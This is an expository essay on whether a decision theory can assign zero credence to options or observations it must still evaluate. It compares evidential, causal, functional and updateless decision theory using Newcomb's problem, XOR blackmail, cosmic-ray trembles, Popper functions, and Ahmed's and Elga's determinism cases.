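# Whether a decision theory can assign zero credence to a possibility it must plan for

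## Zero credence, plans and the theories involved

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A particular decision theory is a general rule for selecting an act based on what the agent believes and wants. An agent that knows which rule it follows can often work out in advance what it will do, and so become certain that it will never take some of its options or meet some situations. But the rule's recommendation may depend on a comparison with those same options and situations.

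Suppose a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert. The driver wants payment once they reach town and cannot enforce it, but she always predicts correctly whether a traveller will pay, and she rescues only those who will. A traveller can refuse only in town, and nobody who would refuse ever gets there, so it is unclear what she predicts about someone who would refuse. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor*, a short wiki entry, traces this difficulty to a contradiction in the idea of the refuser being in town. Chris_Leong (2020), in *Conditional Consistency*, calls such scenarios "conditionally consistent", meaning that their descriptions are consistent only if the agent chooses in a certain way.

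### Credence, and what goes wrong at zero

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One traditional way to measure it is by betting. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

Agents also have credences on a supposition: how likely is A, supposing B? The usual definition is the ratio formula:

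P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than zero.

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. If P(B) is zero, P(A and B) is zero as well, and 0/0 has no value. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the fault here lies with the formula, because conditional probabilities can make perfect sense even when the condition has probability zero. (His own proposal is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion and stop defining it by a ratio.)

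Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, has the same gap. Under this rule, an agent that learns only E should replace its credence in any X with its old credence in X given E. If its old credence in E was zero, the rule supplies no new credences. A proposition that starts at zero credence also stays there, whatever the agent learns.

Regularity, the requirement that every possibility get a credence above zero, would keep the problem from arising. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis among those who have proposed some version of it, though he rejects it himself. He points out that regularity is hard to reconcile with conditionalization, because an agent that learns E moves to credence 1 in E and so to credence 0 in its negation, which had been a possibility. Infinite sets of possibilities also pose a problem, since no ordinary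 probability function can give a positive value to every number that a random draw between 0 and 1 might produce.

Another weakness matters more here. Strict regularity reserves zero credence for contradictions. But if an agent's decision procedure is deterministic, its output on a given input is the same kind of fact as the result of a sum, and the claim that it outputs something else is a contradiction. An agent that has worked out its own output could therefore give zero credence to all its other options and still be regular. Whether regularity helps depends on first deciding what counts as possible, which is much of what is in dispute.

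### Four theories and one test case

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem on which decision theorists most often test their theories. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

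Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by the expected value of the world given that the agent performs it. "Expected value" means the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and "given" is defined by the ratio formula. Given one-boxing, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. The calculation needs a positive credence in each act, and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT leaves any act of probability zero out of the comparison.

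Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, the boxes are already filled. If p is the agent's credence that the closed box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for any p. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see inside the closed box. She would advise taking both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. The argument for one-boxing is that past one-boxers nearly always left with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. In a common formal version of CDT, the agent takes a model of causes and effects, sets its own act directly, and recomputes only what the act affects. This calculation does not divide by the credence in the act,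 so CDT can put a value on an act that the agent is sure it will not perform.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced as a rival to both CDT and EDT, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It treats the agent and an accurate predictor like two working calculators that give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that imagines its procedure outputting "two boxes" must also imagine that the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not arise from a prediction. If a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, FDT recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it,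 because the lesion does not depend on what the decision procedure outputs. However, FDT relies on counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause could not have been true. "If my procedure had returned a different answer on this input" resembles "if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such conditionals exists, and they regard this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

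Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates plans, or policies, which assign an action to every observation the agent might make, including those it expects never to make. The theory goes back to a post by Wei Dai, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009 and which did not yet use the name. In the definition on LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent picks the plan that looks best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, then follows it. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so a plan amounts to a single act, and UDT recommends one-boxing. When an observation comes first, EDT and CDT agents drop the branches it rules out. The forum post *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains that a UDT agent uses the observation only to determine which part of the plan applies, and still considers the other branches when evaluating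 plans.

### The puzzle

With these definitions in place, the difficulty in the desert example can take a general form. Four claims each look reasonable:

1. The agent knows which decision theory it follows.
2. It is therefore certain that some possibility will not occur.
3. Its reason for acting as it does depends on the value of that possibility, that is, on how things would go if it did occur.
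4. At credence zero, that value is undefined or arbitrary.

If all four hold, the agent's reason for acting depends on a quantity that is undefined or could take any value. The traveller pays because refusers die in the desert, but that also means no refuser ever reaches town.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited correspondence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares argues that considering impossibilities is a normal part of deliberating. He is replying to an anonymous reader who suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent, which would make a theory's recommendations in them irrelevant. Soares answers that a deterministic procedure considers several acts but performs only one, so the others were impossible from the start, given a full enough description of the procedure. For him, the question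 is which impossibilities an agent should imagine. In his example, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. A CDT agent knows that it cannot escape, but its calculation treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it weighs its options as though escape were possible.

Soares is right that inconsistency in the untaken branches does not make an example defective, since every example with a deterministic agent has it. But claim 4 still stands. Ordinary deliberators do not know, while they deliberate, which of their options are impossible, and they can give each of them some credence. The puzzle concerns an agent that does know, and the fact that everybody imagines impossibilities does not settle what value this agent should put on an option it knows is impossible.

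### The value of a plan

UDT's way of scoring plans makes part of the puzzle tractable. In its simplest form the expected value of a plan is

V(plan) = Σ P(o given plan) × V(what the plan does at o),

where the sum runs over every observation o that the agent might make. The probability of an observation can vary with the plan, because other agents may respond to what they predict the agent would do.

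XOR blackmail illustrates the formula, using figures from *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A perfectly accurate and honest predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. Under the plan "pay if a letter comes", the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites, and the owner pays $100. In the other 1%, no letter comes and the termites cost $10,000. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−$100) + 0.01 × (−$10,000) = −$199. Under the plan "refuse if a letter comes", the letter arrives only when there are termites, and the plan is worth 0.01 × (−$10,000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$100. Refusing is better, but an EDT agent holding the letter would pay, because paying would prove that the house has no termites.

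Under the paying plan, the probability that a letter arrives at a house without termites is 0.99. Under the refusing plan it is zero, because the owner would refuse to pay in that situation. If the owner chooses the refusing plan, the situation therefore has probability zero, though it could arise under another plan. The arrival of a false letter has probability zero under every plan, because the predictor is honest and never wrong.

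The two kinds of zero credence need different treatment. If a situation has zero credence under every plan, its term drops out of every sum, so what the agent plans to do there makes the plan no better or worse. A commenter on the forum post *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* points out an exception: a predictor in a possible situation might base her behaviour on what the agent would do in the impossible one. Unless something like this makes the impossible situation relevant, an undefined value there does no harm.

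When a situation has probability zero only under the chosen plan, its term also drops out of that plan's sum, but the plan's instruction for that situation may be why the plan scores well. In an example from LessWrong, Alice will retaliate if Bob steals from her, even though retaliating would do her some harm. Suppose Bob reads her perfectly and steals only from people who would let it go. If Alice plans to retaliate, theft has probability zero and she never suffers that harm. If she changes that one instruction to "let it go", theft becomes certain. The instruction greatly affects the plan's score by changing the probability of theft, even though its own term is zero. An agent that ignored the instruction because theft will never happen would no longer deter theft.

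In the desert case, the traveller who plans to pay reaches town. The rejected plan, refusing to pay, is the one that gives reaching town a probability of zero, so the money a refuser would save there adds nothing to that plan's expected value.

All this requires a probability for each observation given each plan. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory with a function that takes any plan and returns the probabilities of what would follow. The function is part of the set-up, so it covers even plans the agent will never adopt. If the agent had to derive these probabilities by the ratio formula from its credences about its own plan, being certain of its plan would again give 0/0 for every other plan. The updateless formula therefore handles observations that a plan excludes, but it does not explain how an agent certain of its plan could assess the alternatives.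 It takes those assessments as given.

### Acts, observations and other agents' moves

The traveller example involves one sort of excluded possibility, an act of the agent's own. The agent's self-knowledge rules the act out, though the agent would ordinarily describe it as open to it. This is the hardest case for EDT, because the act with zero credence is one that the theory has to evaluate. An agent certain that it will take $1 has no way to work out what taking $100 instead would be worth.

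An excluded observation, such as the theft in Alice's case, is something that would happen to the agent. Another party's response to the agent's plan usually rules it out, and the agent can see how a different plan would have allowed it. The distinction between the two zeros matters most here.

The excluded possibility can also be another player's move. Game theorists often solve a game by backward induction, settling the last move first and reasoning back to the opening. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who has written with Soares on FDT, notes in the MIRI correspondence that this method can begin from a point the players would have reached only if they had not been rational to begin with. Here the agent excludes the move because of a belief about the other player, not necessarily because of its own plan. If the other player made the move anyway, that belief would be the first thing to doubt.

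## An option the agent is certain it will not take

Choosing between a donut and a year of torture should be easy under any decision theory. EDT compares the expected value given each option. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, points out that a perfectly rational agent has trouble making this comparison. Such an agent has no chance of choosing the worse option. If it knows this about itself, its credence in choosing torture is zero, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 and the expected value given torture is undefined. The agent is certain to take the donut because the donut is better, but this certainty leaves EDT without one of the two expected values needed to show that it is better.

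One could patch the theory by leaving out every act of probability zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT does, but the theory would then recommend whatever act the agent is certain it will take, however bad. It would recommend the donut only because no other option is left to evaluate. If the agent were certain that it would choose the torture, the theory would recommend the torture for the same reason.

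In many everyday decisions the problem does not arise, because the agent compares its options before it is certain which one it will take. Hájek notes that an agent can be sure it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and until it works this out, it can give each option some credence. The problem remains for an agent that sees the answer at once, as almost anyone would with the donut, though Hájek holds that such an agent does not deliberate at all. It also remains for an agent that has made up its mind and wants to check its reasoning.

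### Fallible agents and Good's theorem

Pruss first thought the problem was minor, because real agents are fallible and always have some chance of choosing badly. He is not entirely satisfied with this answer, because even a quite imperfect person seems to have no chance of picking a year of torture over a donut.

His other reason concerns Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, which is about the value of information. On the usual interpretation, under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice has at least as high an expected value when it is made with more information. Suppose one of two boxes holds $100, and the agent may look inside both before picking one. An agent that picks blind gets $50 on average, while one that looks first gets $100.

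This holds only for agents that use information well. An agent that panicked at the sight of money and grabbed the wrong box would do better not to look. The usual interpretation of the theorem therefore needs a perfectly rational agent, which an appeal to fallibility rules out. But the problem remains for a perfectly rational agent, because once it has looked and is certain to take the full box, it has no defined expected value for taking the empty one. Pruss accepts that the theorem is still true as mathematics. He thinks one could probably extend it to the limiting case of agents that come ever closer to perfection, though he would rather not have to.

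### Do deliberating agents have credences in their options?

Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent has the credence that causes the trouble. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not give credence 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, it gives them no credences at all. Levi's slogan for the strong thesis is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Other people may still have credences about what the agent will do, and Levi allows the agent to have them about its own later choices.

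The best-known argument for the strong thesis relies on the traditional link between credences and bets. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $10 if it takes the donut. The agent wants the donut anyway, so it can buy the ticket at any price up to $10, take the donut, and lose nothing. Its betting rate for the donut is therefore 1, even if it prefers the donut only slightly. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if betting rates are credences, the agent must be certain that it will choose one of its best options. He also holds that an act the agent is certain it will not perform is not an option for it. Only the best acts would then be options, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has credences in its options. Pruss describes much the same collapse to zero, but Levi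 takes it as a reason to reject the credences that lead to it.

Spohn has a different version, which Rabinowicz reconstructs with numbers. Suppose option A is worth 4 units less than option B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which is enough to make A the better choice, so the agent buys the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds but a net gain of only 2, so the agent turns it down. The odds an agent accepts are normally a measure of its credence, but here the agent responds only to the size of the gain, so its bets don't measure its credence in A.

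Rabinowicz and Hájek both reply that credences are different from betting rates. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz also objects that an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and take the donut as a package without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Likewise, a motorist behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not just to accelerate. Levi answers that in his scenario the package is itself one of the options, and the agent has no doubt that it can carry the package out. He concedes that his argument assumes that credences are betting rates. An agent could have some other kind of credence in its options, he writes, but that credence would be useless for deliberation.

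Spohn also argues that these credences are useless, since an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act may be. Hájek replies that EDT, read literally, does use the probability of the act, as the denominator in the ratio formula. The decision theorist James Joyce is more exact, observing in a passage Askell quotes in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that act probabilities "wash out" of the calculation in both EDT and CDT. If an agent doubles its credence in an act without changing what the act is evidence for, the numerator of the ratio doubles too, so the result stays the same. This is true of every positive credence, however small, but at zero the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

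Hájek's main objections to the strong thesis concern its effects on the agent's other beliefs. Someone who this morning gives an even chance to ordering red wine tonight would have to lose that credence when deliberation starts and form a new one when it ends, and neither change would come from conditionalizing on evidence. Lacking credences about the options would also leave the agent without credences about other things. If a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no credence that she will worry, because it would have to equal his credence that he will go there. The thesis also implies that onlookers can have a view about what the agent will do when the agent cannot, although the agent usually has better evidence, including its own inclinations.

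Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the strong thesis, or one reading of it. They regard such gaps in credence as ordinary. An airport arrivals board gives no information while its flaps are turning, and a detective who learned something important at lunch may have no settled credence in the butler's guilt until she has thought it through. They argue that deliberation is another case of updating that takes time.

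A deeper argument draws on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. A person who wonders whether she believes it is raining normally considers whether it is raining, rather than inspecting her own mind. In the same way, if a guesthouse owner asks whether she will have toast, she considers whether to have it. If the owner then asks whether she expects to order toast today, she can only treat this as the same question. While she is choosing, she learns what she will do by deciding, and a forecast based on her past breakfasts cannot replace the decision.

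Joyce, who rejects the strong thesis, ends up close to this position. His reply to Levi is that agents need beliefs about their own decisions, and that these beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. In his model, the agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises and falls as the act looks better or worse to it, and deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain. But he agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, and he holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that he and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not. (Askell doubts that the reasoning Joyce rejects is always a fallacy. Someone who enjoys defying predictions can sensibly take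 a forecast of his own behaviour into account.)

Joyce's model may explain why a credence of zero is often harmless. An agent that starts out undecided compares the donut with the torture while it has positive credence in both, and its credence in the torture reaches zero only when the comparison is over. An agent that is certain from the start may ignore its certainty insofar as that certainty rests on evidence about what it is likely to do. But then it must either return to some positive credence in the torture or make the comparison without any credence in it.

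EDT still gives no answer if the agent has no credence in taking the torture, because the denominator of the ratio is then missing instead of zero. Levi accepts this, and thinks the strong thesis refutes EDT as Richard Jeffrey formulated it, with a probability for every proposition, including acts. The theories that survive evaluate options by the conditional probabilities of consequences given acts, without deriving these from credences in the acts. Rabinowicz describes a similar repair. Anyone who adopts the strong thesis and wants to keep EDT's comparison therefore needs another source for conditional probabilities.

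The weak thesis avoids this difficulty because every option has a credence above zero, which keeps the ratio defined. But if the agent already knows that it will decide on the donut, its remaining credence in the torture seems to be only a credence in some kind of accident.

### Adding a tremble

A tremble is a small probability that the agent does something other than what it decided to do. Game theorists use the same device for moves that a rational player would never make. If the agent's hand has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping and pressing the button for torture, the expected value given torture is defined again and is very low, as it should be.

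An example from Soares, in the MIRI correspondence, shows how a tremble can mislead. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do. If it learns that this has happened, it will also need a hospital visit that costs $1,000. The agent knows that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes it. EDT therefore assigns these values:

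Value given that it takes the $100: $100 − $1,000 = −$900

Value given that it takes the $1: $1

An EDT agent takes the $1. Its belief about itself is also correct, because it takes the $1 whenever no ray interferes.

Making the rays rarer does not help. If they strike with probability ε, the agent also takes the $100 with probability ε, so the probability of a ray given that the agent takes the $100 is ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. The example is therefore a reason for caution about Pruss's idea of treating the perfect agent as the limit of imperfect ones, because a series of ever more reliable agents of this kind approaches an agent that never makes a mistake but always gives up $99.

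EDT gives the opposite advice if the agent instead knows that it will take the $100 unless a ray strikes. It would then take the $1 only if struck, which brings a $1,000 hospital bill, so taking the $1 is worth $1 − $1,000 = −$999. Taking the $100 is worth $100, so EDT recommends it. In both cases EDT recommends the act the agent already expects to take, and EDT's comparison of the two acts gives the agent no reason to prefer the expectation that would leave it richer.

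If an agent would perform an act only by mistake, conditioning on that act gives the expected value of making the mistake. The −$900 correctly estimates what happens when a ray makes the agent take the $100, but not what would happen if the agent took it on purpose.

Taking money does not attract cosmic rays, so a CDT agent holds the probability of a ray fixed at ε whichever option it considers. The $100 is worth $100 − $1,000ε and the $1 is worth $1 − $1,000ε, a difference of $99 for any ε. The agent therefore takes the $100, which contradicts the claim that it would do so only if struck by a ray. Soares says that FDT makes the description inconsistent for similar reasons, and he counts this as a merit. Telling an EDT agent the right facts about itself can steer it into a bad outcome, but this fails with a CDT or FDT agent because the supposed facts turn out to be false.

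Someone who favours trembles could stipulate a harmless one, such as a slip of the finger unconnected with anything else the agent cares about. The $100 would then be worth $100, but only because of that stipulation. An agent that is sure it would never choose torture might reasonably believe that if it did, something must have gone badly wrong with its mind. To leave that belief out of the calculation, the agent has to separate what the act would indicate from what it would cause, and EDT does not separate them.

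### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The ratio formula could also give up its place as the definition of conditional probability. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a value directly to P(A given B) for every pair of propositions, including pairs in which B has probability zero. The ordinary probability of A is then its probability given a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not". One of the axioms is a product rule:

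P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

If C is a tautology, the rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the ratio formula. When P(B) is zero, the equation is 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A given B). A conditional probability now exists, but the agent's unconditional credences do not determine it.

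Hájek argues for this approach with examples in which the ratio is undefined but the answer is clear. If a random process picks a point uniformly from the surface of a perfectly round Earth, the probability that the point lies exactly on the equator is zero, because a line has no area. Yet given that it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Similarly, he argues that the probability that a fair coin lands heads given that someone tosses it is 1/2, even if there is no such thing as the probability that she will freely choose to toss it. Frank Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, wrote in 1929 that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p.

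This approach works for the donut and the torture. Hájek holds that the probability of any possible proposition given itself must be 1, even if its unconditional probability is zero. So, given that the agent takes the torture, it is certain to suffer torture. The option's description includes the suffering, so the agent needs no further facts to rank torture below a donut.

The value of most options depends on further facts, however, and a Popper function leaves these open. Suppose we change the cosmic-ray example so that the agent is certain that it will take the $1 and certain that no ray will strike. Taking the $100 now has probability zero. Let q be the agent's probability that a ray has struck, given that it takes the $100. The expected value of taking the $100 is

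$100 − $1,000q,

which is more than $1 if q is below 0.099 and less than $1 if q is above it. The axioms allow any q from 0 to 1. An agent that thinks "only a ray could make me do that" has a q of 1 and arrives at −$900 again.

Symmetry settles the value in the equator example, but no such symmetry settles q. The agent could take the limit of ever smaller trembles, but the answer would depend on which kind of tremble it imagined. It could look at other people who have faced the same choice, but those who took the $100 on purpose differ from it in the respect that matters, since it is certain that it would not. Or it could ask whether taking the $100 would cause a ray to strike. That gives a sensible q of 0, but it relies on causal beliefs, which EDT was meant to do without.

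A Popper function helps only if the rejected option is logically possible. Given a contradiction, it assigns probability 1 to every proposition, so torture and freedom from torture would both be certain. An agent that regards its own output as a logical fact, like the result of a sum, may not be able to accept that the rejected option is logically possible. Programs that can prove what they will do, discussed in a later section, illustrate this difficulty.

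### The theory or the agent's state of mind

Critics of the theory disagree about which part of it fails. Hájek blames the ratio formula. Soares argues that EDT goes wrong by relying on correlations that do not reflect what depends on the agent's decision. The agent in his original example has a positive credence in taking the $100, so the ratio is well defined. The example suggests that EDT would still make some bad recommendations even if the problem of dividing by zero were completely solved.

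Levi also rejects Jeffrey's version of EDT, but he denies that a deliberating agent should be in the state Pruss describes. On Levi's account, if an agent is already certain that it will not take the torture, the torture is not one of its options, so it has no decision to make between torture and a donut.

Whether an act the agent is certain it will not perform is still an option depends on what "option" means. Hájek argues that being certain not to do something is different from being unable to do it. A diner who is sure he will order the red wine can still order the white. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, makes a related distinction, although she thinks Hájek dismisses the conflict between deliberation and prediction too quickly. She compares two reasons why a person might have only a 30% chance of running a marathon: she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions, or she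 needs to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker can treat the cases alike, but the runner should not, because she controls whether she keeps up her training but not whether she wins the lottery.

The same distinction counts against Levi's account of the donut case. The agent is certain to avoid the torture, but only its own preferences prevent it from choosing otherwise. Levi's account also makes it hard for an agent to check a decision it is already certain of, since the rejected option is no longer part of the comparison. Hájek's diner can be sure that he will order the red and still want to confirm that it is the better choice, which requires knowing what the white would be worth.

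## Choices fixed in advance by a predictor or by the laws of nature

CDT can put a value on an act that the agent is sure it will not perform, so it escapes EDT's division by zero. But its advice can still depend on outcomes to which the agent gives zero credence. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect and that the agent is certain of this. The payoffs are then as follows, with "impossible" marking the outcomes that would require a mistaken prediction:

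| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 (impossible) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (impossible) | $1,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing is that it brings $1,000 more whether the closed box is full ($1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 rather than $0). But the agent knows that nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 or $0. The only outcomes that can occur are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

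CDT gives these impossible cells positive weight. Suppose the agent is undecided and thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, so its credence that the box is full is 0.5. CDT uses that same credence to evaluate both acts, so two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, and one-boxing is worth $500,000. All but $500 of the value of two-boxing comes from the cell in which the predictor is wrong. The problem remains if the credence changes. An agent certain that it will two-box is also certain that the box is empty, so it prefers the $1,000 from two-boxing to the $0 in the other impossible cell, where it one-boxes and finds the box empty.

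In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment lists Levi among the philosophers who have noted the temptation to one-box when the predictor is infallible, even for someone who would two-box against a fallible one. But if it were right to switch in this way, a tiny drop in the predictor's reliability would reverse the right choice. Teddy Seidenfeld objects that so small a change cannot matter that much.

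Others conclude that the agent has no decision to make. As Sandgren and Williamson report in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open to it. If it regards itself as free, it must treat a false prediction as possible, which the description of the case rules out. Yet an undecided agent can give both acts positive credence, and each act has an outcome that can occur. The description rules out only certain combinations of act and box contents, and CDT's calculation still includes them.

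### A bet on the past

One could also dismiss the case as fantasy, since few people will ever believe that a perfect predictor has foreseen their next choice. Many people do believe in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a bet for an agent that is certain of determinism but still regards itself as free to choose. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. The agent must take one of these bets:

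| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 (impossible) | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 (impossible) |

Nothing the agent does now can affect yesterday, and Bet 1 is $9 better in each column. If p is the agent's credence in P, CDT's values are

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 for any p. But the agent can work out beforehand that it will lose $1 if it takes Bet 1 and win $1 if it takes Bet 2. If it takes Bet 1, yesterday's state did not cause it to take Bet 2, so P is false. If it takes Bet 2, determinism implies that P is true.

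The argument for Bet 1 depends on two impossible outcomes. Bet 1 does better when P is true only because it would win $10, and it does better when P is false only because Bet 2 would lose $10. Without those outcomes, the choice is between losing $1 on Bet 1 and winning $1 on Bet 2.

Ahmed argues that a causal theorist is not entitled to delete these cells. Before deciding, the agent gives P some positive credence. CDT requires the agent to keep that credence when evaluating Bet 1, because taking Bet 1 cannot affect the past. The $10 cell therefore gets a weight equal to the agent's credence in P.

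The cell describes a coherent possibility. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if an agent that takes Bet 2 had taken Bet 1 instead, the past would have been the same until just before the choice. A small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis calls a miracle, would then have led the agent to take Bet 1. P would still have been true, and Bet 1 would have paid $10. But the agent is certain that no such violation will occur. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes. A bookmaker could win $1 from such an agent every time it took the bet.

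Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. There is no such agreement about Newcomb's problem, where some philosophers, including Lewis, defend two-boxing even against a predictor that never errs.

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, suspects that much of the appeal of Bet 2 comes from how Ahmed words the example. If P means only that the past will cause the agent to take Bet 2, the agent can make P false by taking Bet 1, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. CDT gives the same recommendation if the bookmaker pays out according to which bet the agent takes. Ahmed's more careful version makes P a claim about the state of the world on a particular day in 10 million BC, which together with the actual laws determines that the agent takes Bet 2. Schwarz thinks the word "actual"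 invites confusion even in this version. A bet that everything is as it actually is cannot lose, but an agent about to make that bet can reason that if it had bet the other way, something would have been different and the other bet would have won.

Schwarz would prefer to state P as a list of possible states of the remote past, with the agent wanting one of them to have obtained. He then finds the case much like Newcomb's problem and leans tentatively towards the choice that corresponds to Bet 1. But rewording P does not remove the impossible cells. If the agent is certain of the laws and knows what each state on the list leads to, it still knows that Bet 1 will leave it worse off than Bet 2. Schwarz disputes whether this counts against Bet 1 when the agent cannot affect the past.

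### Elga's two cases

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that a very wide class of theories, including revised versions of CDT, cannot deliver everything causal theorists want. His proof uses two cases in which the agent has the same acts and the same credences but wants different things. Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic laws hold, such as those of Newtonian mechanics. The agent's credence in D is above 1/2.

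In "Betting on the laws", an agent endorses D by raising its hand and denies D by not raising it. The agent cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. Since it thinks D is more likely true than false and cannot affect D, it should apparently raise its hand.

In "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that the agent raises its hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to the agent, and not raising its hand is worth a small amount, T. The agent cannot affect whether H is true, and it gains T by not raising its hand in either case. By the usual argument for two-boxing, it should therefore not raise its hand.

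Elga's result covers all suppositional theories, meaning those that value an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT makes the supposition by conditionalizing, while the usual versions of CDT ask what would happen if the agent acted that way. Whatever the method, the resulting probabilities have this form:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
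| Supposing the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it does not | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros are there because H and D together imply the hand goes up, while D without H implies it does not.

In Betting on the laws, raising the hand is worth a, the probability that D is true on that supposition. Not raising it is worth d + f, the probability that D is false. The desired verdict therefore requires a > d + f, and so a > d.

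In Newcomb on the past, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and not raising it is worth Md + T. The desired verdict must hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b ≤ d. This means a is no greater than d, and the two verdicts contradict each other.

A related result in Elga's paper explains where the conflict comes from. A causal theorist wants the probabilities of H and D to stay the same whichever act the agent supposes. Supposing the hand goes up, D can be true only if H is, so H must be at least as probable as D. Supposing it stays down, D can be true only if H is false, so "not H" must also be at least as probable as D. If neither probability changes with the act, the probability of D cannot exceed 1/2. Schwarz puts the point more simply in *Decision-making under determinism*, where he says that an agent cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed while varying its choice.

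EDT doesn't give the second verdict, as one would expect of a theory that recommends one-boxing, and CDT with Lewis's miracles doesn't give the first. On that version of CDT, if D is true and the agent raises its hand, then had it denied D by keeping its hand down, D would have been false and the denial correct. Denying D therefore never looks worse than endorsing it, however strong the evidence for D.

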